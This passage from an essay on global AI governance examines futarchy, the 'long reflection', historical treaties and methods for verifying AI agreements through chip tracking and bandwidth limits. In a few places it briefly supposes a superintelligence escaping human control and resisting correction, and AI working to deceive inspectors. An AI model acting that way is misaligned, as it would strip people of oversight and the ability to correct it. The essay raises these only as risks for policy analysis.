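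Critics also object that Hanson has to use reason to work out what is adaptive. He replies that he doesn't need to judge each norm, because he can reason about the conditions that selection requires, such as variety among cultures. This answer works for his diagnosis but less well for his remedies. In *Our Rationality Future* he offers a choice between drifting into collapse, which he expects, going back to tradition along with poverty and war, and using abstract reason much more thoroughly to choose adaptive norms. He also suggests giving a very competent government a long-term goal, such as having a million people living in space as soon as possible. In October 2026 he wrote that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. People would have to agree on any such method and carry it out, so he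 can't avoid collective choice either.

### Waiting before irreversible choices

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill draw a different lesson from the fact that people may be wrong about values. They think humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, and then take its time before doing anything it can't undo. They call this period the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* describes it as a time for civilisation to work out what is ultimately of value, perhaps before deciding whether to spread to the stars. Ord has suggested it might take centuries, and MacAskill has said it might take a million years.

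The case for waiting is simple if the choice is permanent. Suppose humanity has a 60 per cent chance of choosing good values today and would have a 90 per cent chance after reflecting. Suppose too that a bad choice makes the future worthless and the delay itself does no harm. Reflecting first is then well worth it, unless the process might go permanently wrong, for example because a tyrant takes over or people stop thinking freely. The table uses these invented numbers to show the longest wait that would still be better than choosing today.

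| Yearly chance that reflection goes permanently wrong | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40 years |
| 0.1% | 405 years |
| 0.01% | About 4,050 years |

A million-year wait would be justified only if the yearly risk were below about one in 2.5 million. No institution has a record that could show the risk is that low, and the evidence on how old states fare covers only a few thousand years. Justifying a wait of a few decades takes much less confidence.

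Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection, which would hold off irreversible changes for centuries, would require a world government. Many small choices happen to point in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require controlling far more of life than preventing nuclear war would. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

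Defenders of the idea answer that society would have to avoid only irreversible changes, not those that are merely hard to reverse. Hanson thinks this distinction fails, because with enough effort people could reverse almost anything except extinction. He is right that the line is unclear, but some choices are much closer to irreversible than others. For example, a superintelligence that has escaped human control may be impossible to recall, whereas a country can rewrite a marriage law.

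In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker objects that humanity would have to make irreversible political choices just to become safe enough to reflect. This is a particular problem for AI, because the authority that made the world safe would already exist when the reflection began and would have its own views about how the reflection should go.

People might not reason well even once they were safe. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suggests that deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. Modern standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment, and the commenter says they spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies or frightened them into adopting them. A world without rivals might gradually lose these standards. Others doubt there is much evidence for such permanent backsliding, and science doesn't depend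 on war, since researchers compete to find each other's mistakes. *The Long (Self-)Correction* starts from a similar worry about human error and proposes that people work on their own flaws, including a tendency to trust partial solutions to AI safety too easily.

Hanson accepts that we might be able to slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important decisions. A temporary halt on superintelligence could qualify. It would leave countries free to keep changing their laws, families and beliefs, and nobody would have to vote on what flourishing means. But the halt would have to end, and the one Scher and colleagues propose has no fixed end date.

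## Choosing policies by betting markets

Voters may agree on what they want from AI and still get policies that don't deliver it. Hanson designed futarchy to deal with this problem. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that democracy combines both people's values and their information, but does a poor job with the information. Futarchy would therefore let voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies.

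In *Futarchy*, Hanson blames much of the gap between rich and poor countries on policies that well-informed people knew were bad at the time. He doesn't want to put those people in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the best informed. Instead, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when a betting market clearly estimated that it would raise that measure.

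### An AI licensing rule at 62 or 58

Suppose a global authority combines income, health, safety and freedom into an index from 0 to 100. It opens two betting markets on a proposed licensing rule for AI models. Contracts in both pay $1 for each point on the index five years later. Bets in the "pass" market count only if the authority adopts the rule, and bets in the "fail" market count only if it doesn't.

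The contracts trade at $62 in the pass market and $58 in the fail market, so the rule passes. Everyone in the fail market gets their money back. If the index is 65 five years later, someone who bought at $62 gains $3 and the seller loses $3.

A trader who thinks the rule is useless, and expects an index of 60 either way, can sell at $62 in the pass market and buy at $58 in the fail market. She then expects to make $2 whatever the authority does. If enough money is traded the same way, the gap closes and the rule does not pass. Hanson likes this feature because people who know little have a reason to stay out, and those who overrate themselves eventually lose their money.

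He cites some impressive forecasts. Racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racing experts, orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales. But in futarchy the price determines the policy, which changes what a bet is worth, whereas racetrack odds don't determine who wins and orange juice futures don't determine the weather.

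### When adoption reveals something

The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional price shows what people expect to happen if a policy is adopted, which may differ from what the policy causes. The difference is easiest to see if officials decide and only consult the market. In this invented case, the licensing rule always raises the index by 4 points. Officials have seen the secret result of a test, and traders, who haven't, think its two possible results are equally likely.

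| What the tests found | Chance that officials adopt the rule | Index with the rule | Index without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI systems are fairly safe | 10% | 68 | 64 |
| Current AI systems are dangerous | 90% | 52 | 48 |

If officials adopt the rule, the tests were probably bad, so the pass contract is worth 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 68, or $53.60. By the same reasoning, the fail contract is worth $62.40. The rule therefore seems to lower the index by almost 9 points, although traders know that the rule raises the index by 4.

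If the market decides, the officials' secret no longer affects the choice, but Dynomight argues that a bias remains. In his example, an ordinary coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while a trick coin has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price. The ordinary coin is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for a contract on the trick coin. If traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser won't flip it and the trader will get a refund.

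Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the truth about the trick coin a day before the market closed. Until then, the traders priced the trick coin far above the ordinary one, as Dynomight had predicted. By the close, the prices were right. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the bias is real but says it arises only when new information arrives after the prices are set and before the decision is made. He proposes announcing decisions just before making them and letting people with inside information trade. If the authority didn't know when it would need to act, it could hold a market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options.

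This is a good reply for a decision with a fixed date. An AI authority could also reopen its markets whenever a new test result arrived. But letting insiders trade would mean letting safety inspectors bet on their own findings. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that someone turned about $33,000 into $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president would lose office. The bettor had probably opened the account a week before American forces seized the president. *Mantic Monday* points out that such bets make prices more accurate, but they also give insiders a financial interest in the decision. Senator Chris Murphy suspects that some of the people deciding on war with Iran had such an interest.

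### Traders who gain from a worse choice

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader can profit by getting a worse option chosen, even if he doesn't care about the policy. Suppose safety standard X would bring the index to 70 and trades at $69, while standard Y would bring it to 65 but trades at $50. A trader who knows this can make only $1 on each contract by buying X. Instead, he sells X until its price drops to $60 and buys Y until its price reaches $64. The authority then picks Y and cancels the bets on X, so he loses nothing on X and makes up to $15 on each contract for Y. Other informed traders could stop him by buying X, but only if they had enough money and acted in time.

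One remedy is to make the choice partly random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always taking the option with the highest price doesn't always reward honest forecasts, whereas a rule that gives every option some chance can. The authority might follow the market 99 times in 100 and do the opposite once. Bets on the rare choice would then have to pay about 100 times as much to make careful forecasts of it worthwhile. A city could choose its bus routes this way, but an AI authority could hardly release a model that bettors considered dangerous, even once in 100 cases. It could randomise only among options it already considered tolerable, and somebody would have to decide which options those were.

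Proposers have a stronger motive to distort prices. If a company would gain $1 million from a proposal, it can afford to lose several hundred thousand holding up the price in the pass market. Hanson answers that traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, which works if enough people are watching. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that they may not be, especially when the proposal is vague and traders fear that the proposer knows something they don't. A proposer might also threaten to do damage if its proposal fails. The price in the fail market then drops, and the prices correctly indicate that giving in is better. A large AI developer could, for example, threaten to move its data centres abroad.

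The essay concludes that reviewers have to screen proposals before trading starts, but acknowledges that they could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's. A commenter replied that the danger is more theoretical than practical, because traders would expect one successful raid to lead to others and would cut the price by much more than the sum at stake. That may protect an organisation from obvious theft, but probably not from a proposal whose harm is hard to see.

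People can also attack the measurement that settles the bets, even when trading is heavy. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within minutes or hours, which had $30–40 million of daily trading by March 2026. It finds signs of manipulation concentrated in Bitcoin, the most heavily traded of the six currencies. In the same month, according to The Nation, gamblers pressed the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian to change his report of an Iranian missile strike because their bets depended on it. One of them, who had staked $900,000, threatened his life. Statisticians compiling a world welfare index could expect similar treatment. Hanson's 2013 article, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, calls for measuring agencies with enough duplication, monitoring and independence to deter most corruption.

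### Distant results and flawed goals

A trader who spots a contract priced 10 per cent too low earns 10 per cent if it settles in a year. If it settles in 20 years, she earns less than half a per cent a year and would do better with a savings account. She could profit by selling earlier only if other traders had come to agree with her. Paying interest on the stakes would help, but few people would spend weeks studying a policy for a reward 20 years away.

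Markets also cannot price extinction, because nobody could collect afterwards. Suppose that permitting a new kind of AI would bring the index to 70 with a probability of 95 per cent, and kill everyone otherwise. If extinction counts as zero, the expected index is 66.5, so a ban that would bring it to 67 is better. But traders would ignore the outcome in which they die, since they could not spend their winnings. The pass contract would therefore trade at $70, and the authority would permit the system. This makes betting markets least reliable for the danger that most justifies a global AI authority. The authority could add expert estimates of the risk to its index, but then it would be relying on the experts whom futarchy was meant to improve on.

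The index may stop measuring what people want once the authority chooses policies to raise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the index falls with each reported AI accident, a rule that frightens employees out of reporting accidents would raise it. Well-informed traders would correctly bet that the index would rise under this rule, so the rule would become law. Better forecasting makes this problem worse because it helps the authority find policies that exploit flaws in the index.

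Ordinary governments also chase bad statistics, but a minister can refuse an absurd policy even if it would improve the numbers. Hanson would let courts strike down some changes to the definition of welfare, and voters could amend that definition after a bad experience, but only once they had noticed the damage. Somebody must also write the proposals, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few people might settle the exact question and the values built into it, even if a routine vote then approved their work.

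### What online organisations have decided this way

In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson writes that he first posted the proposal in April 1996, and that organisations have begun to try it only in the last few years. Most trials are in cryptocurrency, where online organisations hold shared funds and the people who own their tokens share in decisions.

The best-documented trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, a blockchain network choosing which projects should receive grants. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, a betting market and the usual grants council each picked five projects from the same list of 22. The aim was to increase the money users deposited in their picks over 84 days. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism had 430 forecasters, who traded with play money.

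The market and the council each chose five projects, two of them the same. Deposits in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than in the council's five, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market picked the two best performers but also the worst. Its forecasts were also far too high. It predicted a total increase of about $239 million for its five choices, while one reader of the results put the real increase at about $31 million. The market used play money, which may explain part of the error, since nobody lost anything by exaggerating.

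Both the market and the council also put Rocket Pool in their top two, but its measured deposits stayed at zero. People seem to have confused money in Rocket Pool itself, which counted, with wider use of its token, which didn't. A council member complained that the council had seen little more than a list of names, and suggested a random selection as a fairer comparison. Optimism answered that the council had been free to collect as much information as it usually did.

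The forecasters also estimated only how much each project would grow with a grant, not how much it would grow without one. This favours projects that would have grown anyway. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later found that the apparent effect of the market's grants was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the projects' earlier growth. So the market may have been fairly good at identifying projects that would grow, but there is little sign that it directed grants to the projects where they would do the most good.

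MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, runs both markets with real money. The goal is usually a higher price for the organisation's own token. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counted 62 decisions in nine organisations since November 2023. Trading since May 2024 came to $2.26 million in 10,318 trades, or around $54,000 per decision, so a moderately rich person could have moved most of these prices. In October 2025 the market rejected a plan to sell $6 million of MetaDAO's tokens to two investment firms at a discount of about 30 per cent. Traders exchanged over $878,800 on that decision, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. The rejection prevented a 7 to 8 per cent dilution of existing holders' share, and a token price should be a good guide to decisions of this sort.

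Ranger Finance is harder to judge. It raised $8 million through MetaDAO in January 2026, and some token holders soon accused its team of misrepresenting the business before the sale. In March the market approved a proposal to liquidate the company's treasury, and more than $5 million went back to the holders. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* reports that by May the company was closing with staff and suppliers unpaid. Its co-founder blamed both the liquidation and a hack at another company. If the accusations were true, the market stopped investors from losing more. But a token price doesn't measure the harm of unpaid wages, and nobody can know what the company would have done with the money.

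In another case from 2026, the market approved a buyout by a group that already held a supermajority of the tokens. According to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*, the size of this stake discouraged other holders from contesting the buyout. The price in such a market is weak evidence of what independent traders think.

By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million in 22 online organisations, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. That sum is small, even though Galaxy invests in cryptocurrency and so has some interest in the field's success. Ordinary prediction markets are much bigger, with more than $20 billion of bets in January 2026, according to The Nation. Mantic Monday reports that sport makes up 81 per cent of monthly volume on Kalshi, one of the two largest, and finds little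 sign that accurate odds on world events have changed what governments do. None of these trials tested a law, a goal decades away or a measure as broad as human welfare.

### A competent government with the wrong goal

People could use futarchy to pursue any goal. In *Power Futarchy*, Hanson observes that chief executives block markets that would raise their company's value because they don't want to lose control. He suggests instead offering them markets they could use for guidance on their own careers. The same method could therefore serve a company's owners or a manager who was exploiting them.

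Hanson hoped to use this power against cultural drift. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* proposes that a large country or bloc put perhaps 30 per cent of the weight in its index on a sacred long-term goal, such as the date when a million people live in space. The rest would go to peace, income, leisure and other things that please citizens now. He chose a sacred goal because people may take pride in sacrifices for it that they would resent making for an ordinary one. He chose the space goal in particular because a collapsing civilisation couldn't reach it.

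The weight given to the long term can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose a policy raises the everyday part of the index by 5 points and lowers the long-term part by 10. With a 30 per cent weight on the long term, the index rises by 0.5 (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10) and the policy passes, but with a 40 per cent weight the index falls by 1 and the policy fails. Hanson would use early markets to estimate which weight gives the best chance of preventing collapse. But traders would have to judge effects over a century or more, and they have little reason to do that well.

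He admits that futarchy might not be good enough, since even the best experts have little idea how a government could change a culture to prevent collapse. He suggests practising on companies, where two thirds of initiatives to change the culture fail. Traders could bet on many linked effects, such as how a new promotion policy affects trust among staff and how that trust affects the share price. Each person could then work on the link they understood best. This is a sensible first step, because there are many companies and their failures are survivable.

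*Dangers of Competent Governance* considers what happens if the method works. Stronger government could do without the competition that weak government left in place, and societies' outcomes would then differ more. Societies that gave their government a harmful goal would decline faster, while those that gave it a helpful one might reverse their decline. Hanson expects these larger differences to be good in the long run, after a possibly painful transition.

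That optimism depends on having many societies. If ten independent blocs each had a 20 per cent chance of choosing a goal that kept them going, the chance that at least one did so would be 89 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single world government with the same odds. Hanson had earlier hoped that a world futarchy with the right goal might prevent collapse. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he concedes that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with the wrong goal.

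| | Goal that keeps society going | Goal that lets society dwindle |
|---|---|---|
| **Incompetent world government** | Falls short, and may decay or break up | Serves its goal badly, and rivals may return |
| **Competent world government** | Can prevent the decline | Suppresses rivals while the decline continues |

Institutional decay belongs in the top row, with the incompetent governments. Better forecasts, simpler laws and honest officials move a government into the bottom row, but they don't move it from the right-hand column to the left, because they don't improve its goals. They make a government with bad goals more dangerous. So people who fear a global authority because governments are clumsy should welcome futarchy, but people who fear it would pursue the wrong goals should be wary of giving it such an effective tool.

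Futarchy lets voters change the goal, which is a safeguard. But comfortable residents have little reason to change it, and a government whose goal is its own survival might gain by making the index hard to amend.

### The comparison with superintelligence

A commenter on *Beware Competent World Govt* noticed that this closely resembles the fear of misaligned superintelligence, which Hanson is usually relaxed about. The commenter argued that superintelligent systems would probably adopt highly effective forms of government, so if a badly aimed government could plausibly cause extinction, the badly aimed systems that set it up could too.

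Hanson gave his usual reply, that many risks come with any descendants and few are peculiar to AI or especially large with it.

The reply shows he is consistent about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't reduce the danger. AI might also make it arrive much sooner. A population that shrinks through low birth rates takes centuries to disappear, and its voters could rewrite the index at any time before then, but a superintelligence might act within years and resist correction.

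Hanson's calm makes more sense if he expects many AI systems with different goals to compete, because a mistake in one system's goals would not then affect everything. It makes much less sense if one project gets far ahead of the rest, as in Forethought's scenario, because the world would then have the competent government he fears, pursuing a goal nobody had voted on.

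## What earlier international controls on technology achieved

Governments have tried for over a century to work together to control dangerous technologies, and some of these efforts are old enough to judge. Four useful cases are the controls on nuclear weapons, ozone-damaging gases, biological weapons and civil aviation. For each, we can ask what the rules controlled, who checked that countries obeyed, what happened to the harm and to useful innovation, and how governments later changed the rules.

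### The plan to own atomic energy

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Atomic Archive's text of his speech, describes a body that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, license all the others and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Baruch wanted the Authority to know more about atomic energy than anyone else so that it could recognise misuse.

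Sole ownership would also have made inspection easier. Because only the Authority could run uranium plants, any other plant would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to work out what it was for, as they must when countries may run their own.

Baruch took most of the plan from an earlier American report, whose main scientific adviser was J. Robert Oppenheimer, but made the terms harsher. Under his version, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the first step, while the United States gave up little until later. The Americans could therefore have abandoned the plan halfway and lost little. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the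 opposite order. Every country would first destroy its atomic weapons, within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems would have been enough to make it fail. By the middle of 1946 the American government was negotiating only for propaganda, and the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and Molotov didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

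The Authority might have struggled even if everyone had accepted it. Its designers assumed uranium was scarce enough to control at the mine, but by the 1950s it had proved more abundant, as Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. They also hoped to give countries "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb, which isn't technically possible. Baruch wanted the Authority to keep revising the line between dangerous and safe activities, but because it would have had a monopoly on weapons research, few outsiders would have known enough to say the line was in the wrong place.

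### Limiting who has the bomb

The body that governments did set up, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was much weaker. It inspects nuclear plants but doesn't run the industry. It was founded in 1957 as a result of President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share reactor technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. Sharing reactor technology also helped India test a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

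The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, but requires them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare each country's records of uranium and plutonium with their own measurements, check plants against their design drawings, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits.

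In March 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to RealClearWorld's *Nuclear Proliferation Is Slow but Frightening* (2021). There were probably six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. There are nine today, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*.

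This comparison probably overstates the treaty's effect. Yusuf (2016), in *Nuclear Futures*, observes that hardly any other part of international security has been studied so much and forecast so badly. Countries also had other reasons to stop. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, believes that Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil because the Cold War had ended. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan probably mattered too. Still, inspections made it safer for a country to go without the bomb, because it didn't have to rely on its neighbours' word that they were doing the same.

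The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons. Their arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, when they totaled well over 50,000 warheads. The total has since fallen to about 12,200, mostly because Washington and Moscow made deep cuts as the Cold War ended, but the number available for use rose by about 130 last year.

The rules have been slow to change. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. Governments took six years to agree on stronger inspection rights, and countries can still refuse them. The conferences that review the treaty work by consensus, and the last three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, failed to agree on a text. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the latest deadlock on Iran. Negotiators had already deleted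 a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and any mention of concern about North Korea's weapons, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Iran also shows how much inspectors depend on the country they inspect. They visited its plants almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA still couldn't say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, so with further enrichment this stock could supply about ten. Military attacks have followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Whether or not Iran is right, a government that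 expects inspections to help an enemy choose targets has a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

### Tighter limits on ozone-damaging gases

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided that rich countries should stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

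They could move this quickly because the protocol lets them tighten limits on gases it already covers without a new treaty. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the rich countries voting and most of the developing ones. The new limit binds every member after six months, including those that voted against it. Members have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for one country to hold out. Adding a new gas still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

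Under the Montreal Protocol, each country reports its own production and trade of ozone-depleting gases, and no international inspectors visit the factories. Members may not trade the gases with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries a reason to join. Developing countries got extra time and a fund to help them pay for phasing out the gases. Scientists around the world also sample the air, and this exposed the most serious known violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

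The ozone layer has started to recover. Susan Solomon and colleagues found in 2016 that the September hole over Antarctica had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometres since 2000. A scientific panel that advises the Montreal Protocol's members expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

Once chemical companies knew the old gases would be phased out, they competed to invent substitutes without anyone having to direct them. Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

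### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, make or keep biological weapons. Whether work on germs and toxins is legal depends on its purpose, so medical and defensive research is allowed. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

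The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became part of the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

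Inspectors might not have caught it sooner, since the equipment that grows anthrax for weapons can also grow bacteria for vaccines. There is still no international inspection system for biological weapons. Governments spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

The Biological Weapons Convention made biological weapons shameful enough that no government now admits to having them, and it left the biotechnology industry free to grow. As far as anyone knows, armies have hardly used such weapons since 1972, but they seldom used them before that either.

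### Competing airlines under common rules

In the 1940s some people wanted international control of aviation, much as Baruch wanted it for atomic energy. Lawyers at a 1944 meeting in the United States discussed an international air force that could strike aggressors at once, but enthusiasm for the idea faded within months, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). At a conference in Chicago later that year, Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body own and run the airlines on the world's main routes. The other governments rejected this and agreed on common rules for airlines owned by individual countries and companies.

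The International Civil Aviation Organization, which grew out of that conference, sets standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and accident investigations. Its council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless most member countries object. A country that can't or won't comply has to tell the others how its rules differ. National regulators handle daily licensing and inspection, and the organisation audits them. The strongest penalty is that other countries can refuse to let unsafe airlines land.

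Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of dying on an airline flight fell almost 40-fold worldwide, from one passenger death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, radar and flight simulators account for much of the improvement, but common rules helped them spread, and investigators publish what they learn from a crash so that every airline can use it.

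Aircraft manufacturers kept innovating, although Boeing and Airbus now make most large airliners. Few other companies try, partly because getting a new aircraft approved is expensive. National regulators can also correct each other. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, China and the European Union grounded the model before the United States did. A single world regulator that trusted Boeing as much as the American regulator did would probably have left the model flying longer.

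### How the four cases compare

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-damaging gases | Biological weapons | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the rules control** | Which countries have weapons, and civilian uranium and plutonium | Production and use of nearly 100 gases | Weapons, but not peaceful research | Aircraft, crews, airports and investigations |
| **Who checks** | International inspectors | Governments, and scientists who sample the air | Nobody | National regulators, with international audits |
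| **What happened to the harm** | Far fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared, but huge arsenals | Ozone is recovering | A vast secret programme, but little known use | Nearly 40 times fewer deaths per boarding |
| **What happened to useful innovation** | Nuclear power spread, then stalled, partly because of cost | Companies found substitutes, some of which warm the climate | Biotechnology grew freely | Aircraft improved, but two makers dominate |
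| **How the rules change** | Slowly, usually by consensus | Tighter limits can bind everyone in six months | By consensus, with no agreement on inspections | By a council vote, though countries may differ |

Narrow bans and shared standards look better in these cases than attempts to direct a whole technology, but we can't compare how they performed because governments never set up Baruch's Authority, the world airline or the international air force. The cases show that governments are unlikely to agree to such bodies, not that the bodies would have run atomic energy or aviation badly.

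Narrow bans can also fail. The ban on biological weapons was as narrow as the ban on CFCs, but one of its most powerful members broke it on an enormous scale. Montreal more likely succeeded because anyone could detect CFCs in the air and companies could sell substitutes. But such conditions don't reliably predict whether a ban will hold. The Hague Convention of 1899 tried to ban projectiles that spread poison gas, but the armies of the First World War largely ignored it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no enforcement, yet the major powers mostly refrained from using gas on each other in the Second World War, probably because each feared retaliation.

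Four cases are also too few to establish a pattern. Three of them, nuclear weapons, ozone and aviation, could be counted as successes, but if half of all narrow international rules worked, a random sample of four would still include at least three successes 31 per cent of the time. These four aren't a random sample either, because people remember famous successes and disasters better than dull agreements that achieved little. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking at how people behaved in such cases instead of relying on how the cases ended, since a single large shock could have changed the outcome. That is sensible, and it makes the details of Baruch's negotiations more useful than his defeat.

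None of these bodies was a world government, so they are weak evidence about one. Each relied on separate states to fund it, carry out its rules and punish offenders. People outside the offender's control exposed some of the worst failures, such as the illegal production of CFC-11. A world government could have forced its way into the Soviet laboratories, but if it had been running them itself, Pasechnik would have had no other country to flee to.

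### What inspectors could count

An AI authority could count advanced chips and data centres roughly as the IAEA counts uranium, because only a few factories make the chips and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a town. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could compare a data centre with its design plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. It also suggests using security cameras to show whether anyone moves or tampers with the chips, and infrared satellite images and suppliers' records to help reveal secret sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because a secret data centre would be difficult to spot.

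Inspectors can't tell from a chip count whether a company is running an existing service such as ChatGPT or training a forbidden model. To separate the two, Scher and colleagues propose, among other checks, limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the groups have to exchange two bytes per parameter, or 200 gigabytes, after every training step. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second would take 4 seconds to send this, while one that carries an eighth of a gigabyte a second would take about 27 minutes. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes, so its users would hardly notice the slower link.

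This check could become obsolete too. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a training method, DiLoCo, that let groups of chips communicate 500 times less in tests on small models. If DiLoCo worked as well on this model, the slow link would add only about 3 seconds to the average step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that spreading training over many small sites would make inspections harder, but argues that whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still reveal violations.

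Algorithms and copies of finished models are much harder to track. If someone takes 25 kilograms of enriched uranium from a plant, the plant's records no longer match its stock, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. A researcher who has thought of a better training method can take it across a border without any equipment.

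*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the inspected treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. That seems right for chips, but rules on AI research would have more in common with the Biological Weapons Convention, because the same research can lead to a useful product or a dangerous one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very hard to build checks that withstand highly capable AI working against them. None of the four cases had this difficulty, since uranium, for example, cannot help its owner deceive inspectors.

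### Faster change and more money

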